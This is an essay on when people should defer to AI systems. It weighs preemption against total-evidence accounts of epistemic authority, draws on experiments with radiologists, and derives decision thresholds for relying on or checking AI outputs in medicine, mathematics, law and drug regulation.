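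Boisseau is right that shared opacity is no reason to trust anything, since a fortune teller's methods are opaque too. Patients trust doctors partly because other doctors can follow and criticize their reasoning. Nobody can follow a large neural network's reasoning in this way, so trust in it has to rest more on its record in tests. Majszak and Sartori's more modest claim could still hold, because a good enough record could justify that trust.

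Bell suggests setting aside the definition of an epistemic authority and, for each question, treating an AI system as if it were a human giving testimony, unless a known difference between the two matters to that question. Bell also suspects that there is no fact about what an epistemic authority is, only various possible definitions. Setting the definition aside seems sensible, because a doctor looking at a machine's output has to decide what to believe whichever definition is correct.

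### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

In Zagzebski's version of preemption, an authority's verdict replaces one's own reasons. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) explains that this view draws on the work of the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz held that a legitimate authority's instructions replace some of the reasons people would otherwise act on, and Zagzebski extended the idea to belief.

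The main argument for preemption is about track records. Suppose a machine answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and a person answers 70 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 34 questions, and the machine will be right on 27 of those. The person would get 90 right by always following the machine, but only about 80 by keeping their own answer in a random half of the disagreements. Overruling the machine improves the result only if the person can pick out cases where it is more likely to be wrong than right.

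In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) accepts that some AI systems could be authorities but argues that the usual objections to preemption are stronger for machines than for people.

The first is uncritical deference. An authority can overlook something a non-expert knows. Lange worries that users will assume a very accurate system has already considered their own reasons, and so give up those reasons too easily, although the system may never have had the information.

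The second is entrenchment. Someone raised in a community with bad authorities may never find a reason to question them, because the authorities also decide what counts as a good reason. AI systems can make this worse by selecting what people read. Lange adds that AI systems lack the usual signs of failure. A human expert working beyond their knowledge may hesitate or contradict themselves, but a system may give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. This is true of many systems, but some do indicate where they are unreliable. AlphaFold, for instance, gives low confidence scores to the parts of a structure it is likely to get wrong.

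Lange's remaining objection is that a person who sets aside their own reasons and defers to an opaque system gets no new reasons from it. A doctor who defers to a colleague, by contrast, can ask the colleague to explain.

Lange therefore proposes a total evidence view, on which the machine's verdict counts as a strong reason alongside the user's other reasons. In practice, users should defer to an AI authority unless one of four conditions holds:

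- the question is outside the area in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

These conditions bring the two views closer than their labels suggest. A preemptionist can also stop deferring to a source that turns out to be unreliable or outside its field. When none of the conditions holds, Lange tells the user to defer, as a preemptionist would. The two views differ mainly on the fourth condition. A preemptionist has users set aside their own evidence once they have recognized an authority, while Lange lets them use evidence the authority lacked.

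### One patient and two findings

A likelihood ratio measures how much a finding should change someone's belief that a patient has a disease. It is the percentage of people with the disease who have the finding, divided by the percentage of people without the disease who have it. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have a disease. A machine flags 80% of the ill patients and 4% of the healthy ones, so its likelihood ratio is 20. A doctor using different information makes a certain finding in 50% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones, so the ratio for that finding is 5.

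| What is known about the patient | Ill patients like this | Healthy patients like this | Chance of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| The machine flagged them | 80 | 396 | 17% |
| The machine flagged them, and the doctor independently made the finding | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| The machine flagged them, but the doctor looked and did not make the finding | 40 | 356 | 10% |
| The machine flagged them, and the doctor's finding repeats the machine's information | 80 | 396 | 17% |

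The same calculation works with odds. The odds of disease start at 1 to 99. The machine's finding multiplies them by 20, giving 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%. The doctor's independent finding multiplies them by another 5, giving 100 to 99, or about 50%.

A doctor who follows preemption strictly will estimate the probability at 17% in each of the last four rows. That is too low if the doctor has made an independent finding and too high if the doctor has looked for one and found nothing. It is right in the last row, where the doctor has only noticed a shadow that the machine's estimate already includes. A doctor who counts the shadow again will arrive at 50%, about three times the correct figure.

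So the total evidence view gives better answers, but only if the doctor knows how much their evidence overlaps with the machine's. A preemptionist could reply that the machine is an authority only on what the image shows. The doctor would then defer to it about the image and add the patient's history separately, and the two views would give the same answer. But the doctor would still have to know which of their impressions came from the image.

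### What happens when people may overrule the machine

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested whether doctors can combine evidence in this way. In their experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They read some images alone and others with an AI system's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The system used only the images, so the history could add new information. For example, a cloudy patch is more likely to be pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, and more likely to be cancer if the patient doesn't.

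The system had a discrimination of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' judgments reached 0.88, which was better than 86% of them. The radiologists' judgments evidently contained information that was missing from the system's predictions.

However, seeing the system's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, even though their own estimates moved 18% closer to the predictions. The predictions improved accuracy when the system was confident that a condition was absent or when the radiologist was unsure, but reduced it when the system was unsure or when the radiologist had been confident that nothing was wrong.

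Agarwal and colleagues explain this by two mistakes. The radiologists gave the system's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of what they had seen in the same image, so they counted some evidence twice. The first mistake alone would only have reduced the system's benefit, but the second can make a decision worse than it would have been without the system. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should leave most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the system alone.

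Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test. The specialists could all have been wrong about a patient, but the main result also held when the researchers defined the correct answers in several other ways.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in ten datasets covering over 41,000 judgments, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. The AI was right in 77% of cases. People changed their minds only 34% of the time when it correctly contradicted them, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it wrongly contradicted them.

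These averages allow a rough comparison with preemption. In every 100 cases, the AI contradicted people about 34 times and was right in 21 of them. People chose when to follow it and were right in between 17 and 18 of the 34. If they had always followed it, they would have been right in 21. Results varied by task, however, and in some tasks people with advice did better than the AI alone.

Berger and colleagues propose having a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points on average. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right, about twice as often as people who had already formed a view. The second person also accepted the AI's mistakes more often, but there were fewer of those.

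The arrangement needed another person in 22% to 49% of cases, and some of the gain may come from having that extra person. The gain also depends on the people being competent. In a further comparison with AI systems that explained their advice, the arrangement did worse in three of 16 conditions, all from a test of spotting fake hotel reviews in which people alone were right 51% of the time.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, reports that judges often depart from algorithmic recommendations, and that in one study some of them did better than the algorithm. An institution that kept records could identify the people who overrule well. But not everyone can be relied on to overrule in the right cases. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment in which human monitors were less likely to step in when a recommendation was among the least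 accurate.

Advice can also help people a lot. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in about 75% of consultations with AI and 62% without it. But a gain over unassisted doctors doesn't show that doctors should be free to overrule the system, because that depends on how well the system would do alone. In an earlier trial, from 2024, doctors scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it, but the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unassisted doctors, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

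Other experiments found too much deference. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes one in which people received wrong answers from an AI. Their accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, their confidence rose from 30% to 76%, and the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes another, in which more than 1,300 teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI had given it. These results support Lange's worry about uncritical deference, but they don't show that deference does harm overall, because people who defer to a system also benefit from its right answers.

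The two sets of results may be compatible. Radiologists have their own views to defend, while people who would otherwise have answered "I don't know" have little reason to resist a confident answer. Both groups are poor at telling when the machine is wrong.

The evidence favours the total evidence view of which conclusion is best supported, because the radiologists' knowledge could improve on the system's predictions. But it doesn't favour asking each user to weigh their own knowledge against the system's output. A hospital would probably do better to have doctors record their own judgment before they see the system's, and then let a tested formula or a second doctor combine the two. This would also keep doctors in practice, which is one of Lange's reasons for rejecting preemption. Someone with no such arrangement and no information that the system lacked will usually do best to defer to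 a system with a better record than their own.

### How a layperson could recognize a machine authority

Deferring to an authority is a good policy only for people who can identify one. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) points out a tension for laypeople, who have to use their own evidence to choose an authority and then believe its claims on its authority. They have to make that choice without the knowledge that makes someone an expert.

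In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use when two experts disagree: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified people think of each, the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Bell notes that people now face the same problem when two AI systems disagree. These kinds of evidence are not equally useful for choosing between machines.

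Arguments give a layperson little help in deciding whether to trust an opaque system. Laypeople often can't assess even a human expert's argument. *Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust*, a Cambridge dissertation, gives the example of a doctor who explains how they chose the drugs and doses for a cancer treatment. An explanation detailed enough to justify the choice would be too technical for the patient to judge. Goldman thought laypeople could still learn something from how well each of two experts answers the other's objections. But a language model can produce a fluent answer to any objection, so its fluency is weak evidence that it is right.

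Explanations may even mislead. A study of 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals found that explanations may lead people to worse decisions than recommendations alone (reported in Wright, 2026, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*). *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) raises a related concern about the "reasoning" that many chatbots display before they answer. This text can improve the answer, but it doesn't always reflect how the model reached it, and users often see only a summary written by a smaller model. It still looks like careful thought, which people take as a sign of authority. The paper recommends against asking models to give users reasons for their outputs, but that goes too far where the reasons include something people can check, such as a calculation or a proof.

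Agreement among experts is valuable only if they reached their conclusions at least partly independently. Goldman compared experts who merely repeat one another to a guru's followers, whose number adds no weight to the guru's opinion. Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so a user who gets the same answer from three chatbots has learned much less than they might think.

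Lange counts freedom from social and economic pressure among the advantages of AI authorities. A machine has no career to protect, but the company that sells it has an interest in how accurate people think it is. A layperson should therefore ask who measured the accuracy and who paid for the test. The hospitals that bought Epic's sepsis alarm had reason to ask both questions.

Appraisals by qualified people are more useful, since a regulator or a research institute can run tests that no patient could. They are most useful when they specify what the system is for. Lack and colleagues argue that people can legitimately treat a tool as an authority if they understand what it does and doesn't do. For example, a researcher may rely on a chatbot to draft summaries of articles they have chosen if they compare the summaries with the originals and know that the chatbot doesn't check whether the articles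 are true or look for missing ones.

A track record is usually the best evidence of reliability. Goldman pointed out that a layperson who can't judge an astronomer's eclipse prediction can still see whether the eclipse happens. Lack and colleagues give the more ordinary example of a washing machine that predicts when it will finish, whose owner soon learns how far to trust its predictions.

Most people can't do this for a cancer detector, because they have few mammograms and may wait years to learn whether a reading was right. They have to rely on a record that other people collected. A machine's record is easier to collect than a doctor's in one respect, because researchers can run the same version on thousands of old cases with known outcomes. But the record has to come from the same kind of task, because Epoch AI found that two models with almost the same benchmark scores can differ widely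 at real work.

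## Whether the threshold of trust should differ between domains

A track record gives users an estimate of how likely an output is to be right, but they still have to decide what likelihood is high enough to act on. Mathematicians reject a proof with a single gap in it, while radiologists recall women for more tests even though most of those women do not have cancer. Most of this difference comes from the harm done by errors and delays in each field and the effort checking takes, rather than from a stricter standard of truth in mathematics.

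### A rule for relying and a rule for checking

Suppose someone gains B by relying on a right output and loses L by relying on a wrong one, compared with not using the output at all. If the output is right with probability p, relying on it gains pB on average and loses (1 − p)L. Relying is worthwhile when

pB > (1 − p)L

or, after rearranging,

p > L/(L + B)

The right-hand side is the threshold of reliance. If a wrong output does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 90%.

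The user may also be able to check the output first. Suppose a check costs c, catches a wrong output with probability d, and never rejects a right one. It prevents the loss only when the output is wrong and the check catches it, so someone who would otherwise rely on the output should check it when

c < (1 − p) × d × L

With a 1% chance of error, a 90% chance of catching it and a loss of €10,000, a check is worth up to 0.01 × 0.9 × €10,000 = €90.

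A good check also makes it reasonable to use a much worse system. A checked output does harm only if it is wrong and the check misses the error, so using the system with the check is better than not using it when

p > ((1 − d)L + c) / ((1 − d)L + B)

Suppose acting on a correct output gains €100 and acting on a wrong one loses €10,000. Without a check, the output has to be right at least 99% of the time to be worth using. With a €20 check that catches 90% of errors, 93% is enough. If the check catches every error, the threshold falls to 20%, which is the cost of the check divided by the gain from a correct output. This is why mathematicians can use an AI system whose proofs are mostly wrong, if a proof assistant's kernel checks each one.

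The threshold above applies only when going without the output does no harm. If waiting or doing nothing causes harm D, the threshold falls to (L − D)/(L + B). When L and B are equal, the threshold is 50% if waiting does no harm and 20% if waiting does 60% as much harm as an error.

### A lemma, a mammogram, a sepsis alarm and a legal citation

The ratios in this table are invented, but they show how far apart the thresholds can be.

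| Decision | Loss if wrong, compared with gain if right | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Build on a lemma without checking it | 50 to 1 | 98% |
| Recall a woman after a mammogram | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Send her home | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| Send a nurse to assess a patient for sepsis | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| Give antibiotics on the alarm alone | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| File a legal citation without looking it up | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

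A false lemma wastes a lot of work because other mathematicians build on it. If skipping the check saves one day and an error wastes 50 days of other people's work, the threshold for trusting an unchecked lemma is 98% confidence. Even that is too low for a lemma in a long proof. If a proof depends on 100 lemmas and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 37%. To be 99% sure of the whole proof, mathematicians would need to be 99.99% sure of each lemma. For the same confidence in the 1.47 million definitions and theorems behind the Riemann proof, the chance of an error in each would have to be below about one in 150 million.

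No human referee works to that standard. Mathematicians can demand it of a formal proof because a kernel can meet it with a few minutes of computing, and because waiting does little harm. They had waited 167 years for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so another day for the checks made no difference. Before proof assistants, when certainty was harder to get, they routinely relied on theorems that only one or two referees had read.

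A doctor who recalls women after a mammogram when their chance of cancer is above 5% values finding one cancer as much as avoiding 19 false alarms. By the same ratio, the doctor sends a woman home only if she has at least a 95% chance of being healthy. In the Swedish trial, about 30% of the women recalled in the AI group had cancer, and about one in 630 of those sent home had an interval cancer. On average, both decisions easily met these thresholds, though some of the recalled women probably had a chance of cancer well below 30%. A doctor who wanted a mathematician's certainty would have to wait for missed cancers to appear, and some of the women would die of them.

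At Michigan, 12% of the first Epic model's sepsis alarms were correct. By the ratios in the table, that is high enough to justify sending a nurse but not giving antibiotics. However, the nurse's visit helps mainly when nobody has started treatment, and the model flagged only 183 untreated patients with sepsis, or 2.6% of its alarms. That is still above the 1% threshold for a visit. But false alarms also teach staff to ignore later ones, so the loss is greater than the nurse's time. If that raised the ratio to 1 to 30, the threshold would be 3.2% and even the visit would not be worthwhile.

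Filing a citation unchecked saves only the cost of looking it up. If a lookup costs €10 and always reveals whether a case exists, and a fake case costs the lawyer €10,000, the lookup is worthwhile when more than one citation in 1,000 is fake. By the rule of three, confirming that the rate is lower than that would take 3,000 lookups without finding a fake, so most lawyers would do better to look up each citation. Reading the case to see whether it supports the argument takes longer. If that costs €100 and catches 80% of misused cases, and a misused case also costs the lawyer €10,000, reading is worthwhile when more than 1.25% of citations are misused.

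The loss can be far greater than €10,000. Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026), a law firm's alert, warns that submitting fabricated references with an American patent application breaches the applicant's duty of candour, and that a finding of inequitable conduct can make the patent unenforceable. If one fake reference could make a €5 million patent unenforceable, a €10 lookup would be worthwhile if more than one reference in 500,000 was fake.

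### Do the stakes change only what to do?

These calculations separate the evidence, which determines p, from the stakes, which determine B and L. On this view, a developer should report a well-calibrated probability and let users apply their own thresholds. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made a similar argument in 1956, that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave it to others to act on them. The view suits AI systems well because users of the same system may face very different losses.

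Jeffrey was replying to Richard Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner argued that scientists have to accept or reject hypotheses, but no evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so they must decide whether the evidence is strong enough. That depends on how serious a mistake would be. The claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison needs much stronger evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Rudner also anticipated the proposal that scientists report only probabilities. He answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the hypothesis that 95% is the right figure, which could also be wrong.

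Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) to choices that scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. In one example, from research on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists examined the same liver slides and counted different numbers of tumours. Counting the borderline cases makes it more likely that regulators will restrict a harmless dose, while leaving them out makes it more likely that the public will be exposed to a harmful one.

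Developers of AI systems make similar choices when they label their data, as Epic's did when they identified sepsis by billing codes. A hospital could not undo that choice by applying its own threshold to Epic's score. This seems to me a better objection to the division of labour than Rudner's. It doesn't undermine the decision rule, but users need to know what choices went into p before they use it.

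Pragmatic encroachment is the more radical view that the stakes can affect whether somebody knows something. Schmidt and Blatt explain it with an example that Keith DeRose and Jason Stanley made famous. On a Friday, a woman drives past her bank, sees a long queue, and decides to come back the next day because she correctly remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays. If missing the deposit would cost her only a small fine, most people would probably say she knows that the bank will be open. If missing it would be disastrous, many would say she doesn't know and ought to check the opening hours, even though her evidence is the same.

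Opponents of this view, called purists, can agree that she ought to check. If there is a 1% chance that the hours have changed, checking is worth up to 20 cents to avoid a €20 fine, but up to €1,000 to avoid a €100,000 loss. The rule for checking explains the difference without any change in what she knows. Defenders of encroachment reply that people may act on what they know, so if she knew the bank would be open, she could drive home without checking. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether knowing something is always enough to justify acting on it.

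For someone deciding whether to use an AI system, this dispute matters less than the one over inductive risk. Purists and their opponents would both tell the woman to check the opening hours. The dispute over inductive risk concerns hidden choices in the data, which can change the estimate of p and therefore the decision.

### Reliable for whom, and for what?

Schmidt and Blatt apply the idea of encroachment to computational reliabilism, which doesn't specify how often an opaque process must be right to count as reliable. They argue that this threshold depends on the moral stakes, and that false positives and false negatives should have separate thresholds.

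Schmidt and Blatt give the example of a rescue robot that helps the police search places such as a suspected bomb laboratory. One part of its software recognizes doors, and another maps radiation. A mistake about a door may waste a few minutes, but a mistake about radiation could put officers and the public in extreme danger. They conclude that beliefs formed from the radiation map must be right much more often than beliefs about doors for the process to count as reliable, and that whoever vouches for it must give a more thorough justification.

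Schmidt and Blatt also hold that reliability depends on who reads the map. The current version detects radiation from solid objects, but in a contaminated laboratory the radiation may come from something else, and gamma rays can mask alpha and beta rays. An officer who doesn't know this may walk into a contaminated room that looks clear on the map, so certifiers have to assess the officers' training as well as the software. To do this, they need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, which describes the system's main parts, how those parts work together, what problems the developers expect and what the developers have done about them.

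Schmidt and Blatt acknowledge that pragmatic encroachment is controversial and make this part of their argument conditional on it. Their practical advice doesn't depend on it, because a purist who applies the decision rule will also demand more of the radiation map than of the door detector, since L is larger for the map. The rule also gives a numerical threshold once someone has estimated the losses, which Schmidt and Blatt do not attempt.

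One disadvantage of making "reliable" depend on the stakes is that two certifiers could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the map was reliable, because they had different uses in mind. A certificate would be clearer if it listed the error rates and the training that officers need, and separately named the uses for which these were good enough.

### Why a domain is too coarse

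A single threshold for "medicine" or "mathematics" would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others. The table of thresholds has four figures for medicine, from 1% to 95%, and two of them apply to the same sepsis alarm. A hospital may also use AI both to write parking notices and to calculate chemotherapy doses. Uses in mathematics vary in a similar way. A mathematician choosing which approach to try first may reasonably follow an AI system that is right 30% of the time, since a wrong guess wastes only an afternoon.

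The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) offers an alternative. It is a draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. A company first states the question that the model will help answer, and then the model's "context of use", meaning its specific role and scope. It then assesses the model's risk, which depends on two things:

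- Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to the decision compared with other evidence.
- Decision consequence is how serious the harm from a wrong decision would be, taking into account how likely that harm is.

The company next plans how to establish that the model is credible enough for that use, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate. A risky model has to meet stricter performance criteria. The FDA may ask for a full account of a risky model's design and data, but may ask for very little about a low-risk model.

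One of the draft's two invented examples involves a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who would be sent home. Influence is high because the model's output alone determines who goes home, and consequence is high because someone could have the reaction far from help, so the overall risk is high.

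The other example is a camera system that checks whether vials of an injectable drug contain the right volume. A wrong volume could cause dosing errors, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch by other means. The draft therefore rates the model's influence as low and its overall risk as medium.

This fits the decision rule quite well, since decision consequence corresponds to L and model influence is roughly the chance that nothing else catches the model's error, or 1 − d. Multiplying them gives the average harm from a wrong output. The draft does not use numbers, but they would help in the vial example. Suppose the manufacturer measures 100 vials from each batch. If a faulty machine underfills 5% of the vials, the sample will almost certainly include at least one underfilled vial. If it underfills only 0.5%, the chance is about 39%. The sample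 is therefore a good reason to rate the camera's influence as low for widespread faults, but not for rare ones.

With numbers, the company in the first example could also work out how much evidence it needs. Suppose that a day in hospital costs $3,000, and that the average harm from a reaction at home is equivalent to $1 million. The threshold is then 99.7%, so no more than about one in 334 of the people sent home may have the reaction. To confirm this by the rule of three, the company would need about 1,000 people whom the model classifies as low-risk, none of whom has the reaction. Many drug trials enrol fewer people than that. The company could use records from earlier trials, in which everyone stayed in hospital, but only for participants whose data it had not used to build the model.

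The FDA's framework is still not final. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an alert by another law firm, called it a draft on 24 August 2026. Even a final version would be a nonbinding recommendation.

The FDA's discussion paper on medical devices, the subject of that alert, proposes a similar grid for generative AI. One axis runs from giving information to acting autonomously, and the other measures the consequences of relying on an incorrect output. Covington points out that the paper doesn't specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require. The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product's release if strong monitoring followed. That could work for a sepsis alarm, since hospitals learn within days which patients had sepsis, but it would work badly for a system that predicts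 whether a cancer will return within ten years, because some predictions would take that long to check.

### Another regulator, and a rule without a threshold

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has already finalized much the same approach in its *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026), which took effect in the European Union on 23 July 2026. The guideline covers many kinds of computer models, including machine learning, and also combines a model's influence with the consequence of a wrong decision. Both agencies adapted the approach from one engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices, so their agreement is weaker support for it than independent agreement would be.

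The guideline is more explicit than the FDA's draft about how to combine the two ratings. If they differ, the more important one may determine the overall risk, and the company has to justify the result. Under such a rule, a reviewer could justify rating the vial camera high risk because of the consequences alone. The guideline also adds a rating for how far the company's approach departs from what regulators normally accept. The FDA issued the same guideline in June as final but nonbinding guidance, *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026).

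In drug manufacturing, however, the FDA sets no threshold of trust above which firms can skip review. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) quotes Michael Davis, the acting director of the agency's drug centre, as saying that an expert from the firm's quality unit must review and clear any output of an AI agent before the firm acts on it. In an April warning letter, the agency had demanded the same of a manufacturer that had used AI to write specifications and procedures.

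This requirement is sometimes wasteful under the rule for checking. If a review costs $20, catches 90% of errors and prevents a $10,000 loss for each error caught, it costs more than it saves once fewer than about one output in 450 is wrong. If the requirement also covered inspection systems, someone would have to review the camera's result for every vial, which would defeat the purpose of the system in the FDA's own example.

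There is still a case for the flat rule. A manufacturer that estimates its own error rate benefits from a low figure, while patients bear much of the loss if the figure is wrong. An inspector can also check more easily whether somebody signed off a document than whether one document in 450 is wrong. The National Law Review article asks whether firms could review less as a tool proves more reliable, but adds that quality staff have little incentive to do so while regulators may hold them responsible for what they miss. A reasonable compromise would be to require full review until outsiders have confirmed an error rate for a specific use, and then to allow sampling for that use alone.

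### When being right is not enough

So far, everything has had a price, and enough accuracy could always justify relying on an output. Some obligations don't work like this.

Legal scholars have long discussed an imaginary prison yard in which 24 of 25 prisoners attack a guard and one hides. Nobody can tell which prisoner hid, so each has a 96% probability of guilt. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one go free, the threshold for conviction is 10/11, or 91%, and the decision rule implies that a court should convict all 25. Most people think this would be wrong because the court has no evidence about any particular prisoner. If they are right, a defendant is entitled to more than an accurate prediction, which matters when a court uses a score based on how similar people behaved.

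Konrad and colleagues found that legal systems recognize entitlements like this very unevenly. American lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, so an applicant can correct a mistake. New York City requires employers to commission a bias audit before they use software to screen candidates, but the audit gives a rejected candidate no meaningful way to challenge the decision. In criminal cases, a named judge is responsible for the sentence, but defendants often can't examine the proprietary risk score behind it. Here the domain does matter, because the duty to give reasons comes from the relationship between a court and a defendant, or a lender and an applicant. Mathematicians don't wrong anyone by accepting a theorem without understanding why it is true, though they may miss something interesting.

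Courts sometimes need to know the reasoning behind evidence to decide whether it is reliable. Crowell & Moring describe a bankruptcy case, *In re Celsius Network*, in which the court excluded an expert's valuation because the expert could not adequately explain or validate the AI-assisted analysis behind it. The other side had no fair way to test the valuation, even if it was correct. A committee proposed a new federal rule of evidence for machine-generated evidence but paused work on it in 2026.

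The law can also make opaque products more expensive for their makers without banning them. According to Crowell & Moring, the European Union's revised product liability law presumes that a product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't disclose, or can't explain, how an AI system reached an output. An injured person would then not have to prove what went wrong inside the system. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put these rules into national law.

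Karnatak and colleagues argue that accuracy alone never justifies relying on generative AI in serious professional work. The system must also indicate its limits, let users inspect and contest its outputs, and treat them as people whose own knowledge counts. Meeting one of these conditions well can't make up for failing another. A system that overstates its certainty fails to indicate its limits, even when its answer is right.

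This seems too strict as a condition on all such work. An editor who uses an AI system to find spelling mistakes in a medical leaflet, and knows from long experience that it is nearly always right, doesn't need to contest its reasoning. The argument is much stronger when the output affects somebody else. A doctor who uses a system to recommend against surgery may be satisfied with its record, but the patient needs to be able to point out that the recommendation assumes an illness she doesn't have.

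The decision rule also doesn't specify whose gains and losses count. Suppose a lender loses $5,000 when a borrower defaults and makes $500 when one repays. If only the lender's money counts, it should refuse anyone with more than a 9% chance of default (500/5,500). But suppose an applicant who would have repaid loses $4,500 when refused, because they can't buy the car they need for work. Counting that loss raises the threshold for refusal to 50% (5,000/10,000), even though the software and its accuracy haven't changed.

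Adding up everyone's losses can still hide an injustice. A system that is wrong about 2% of people might be wrong about 1% of the majority and 11% of a minority that makes up a tenth of the population. The total harm may be no greater than if the errors were spread evenly, but members of the minority can reasonably complain that the system is wrong about them far more often. Schmidt and Blatt therefore want testers of the police robot to measure how well it detects people from different social groups.

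Sometimes the people harmed by an AI system's errors never chose to rely on it. A robotaxi puts pedestrians at risk as well as the passenger, who accepted some risk in return for a ride. Konrad and colleagues note that regulators collect crash reports on automated vehicles but give pedestrians little opportunity to object to the vehicles' use. Pedestrians may still benefit if the cars replace worse human drivers, but only a public authority can weigh that benefit on their behalf.
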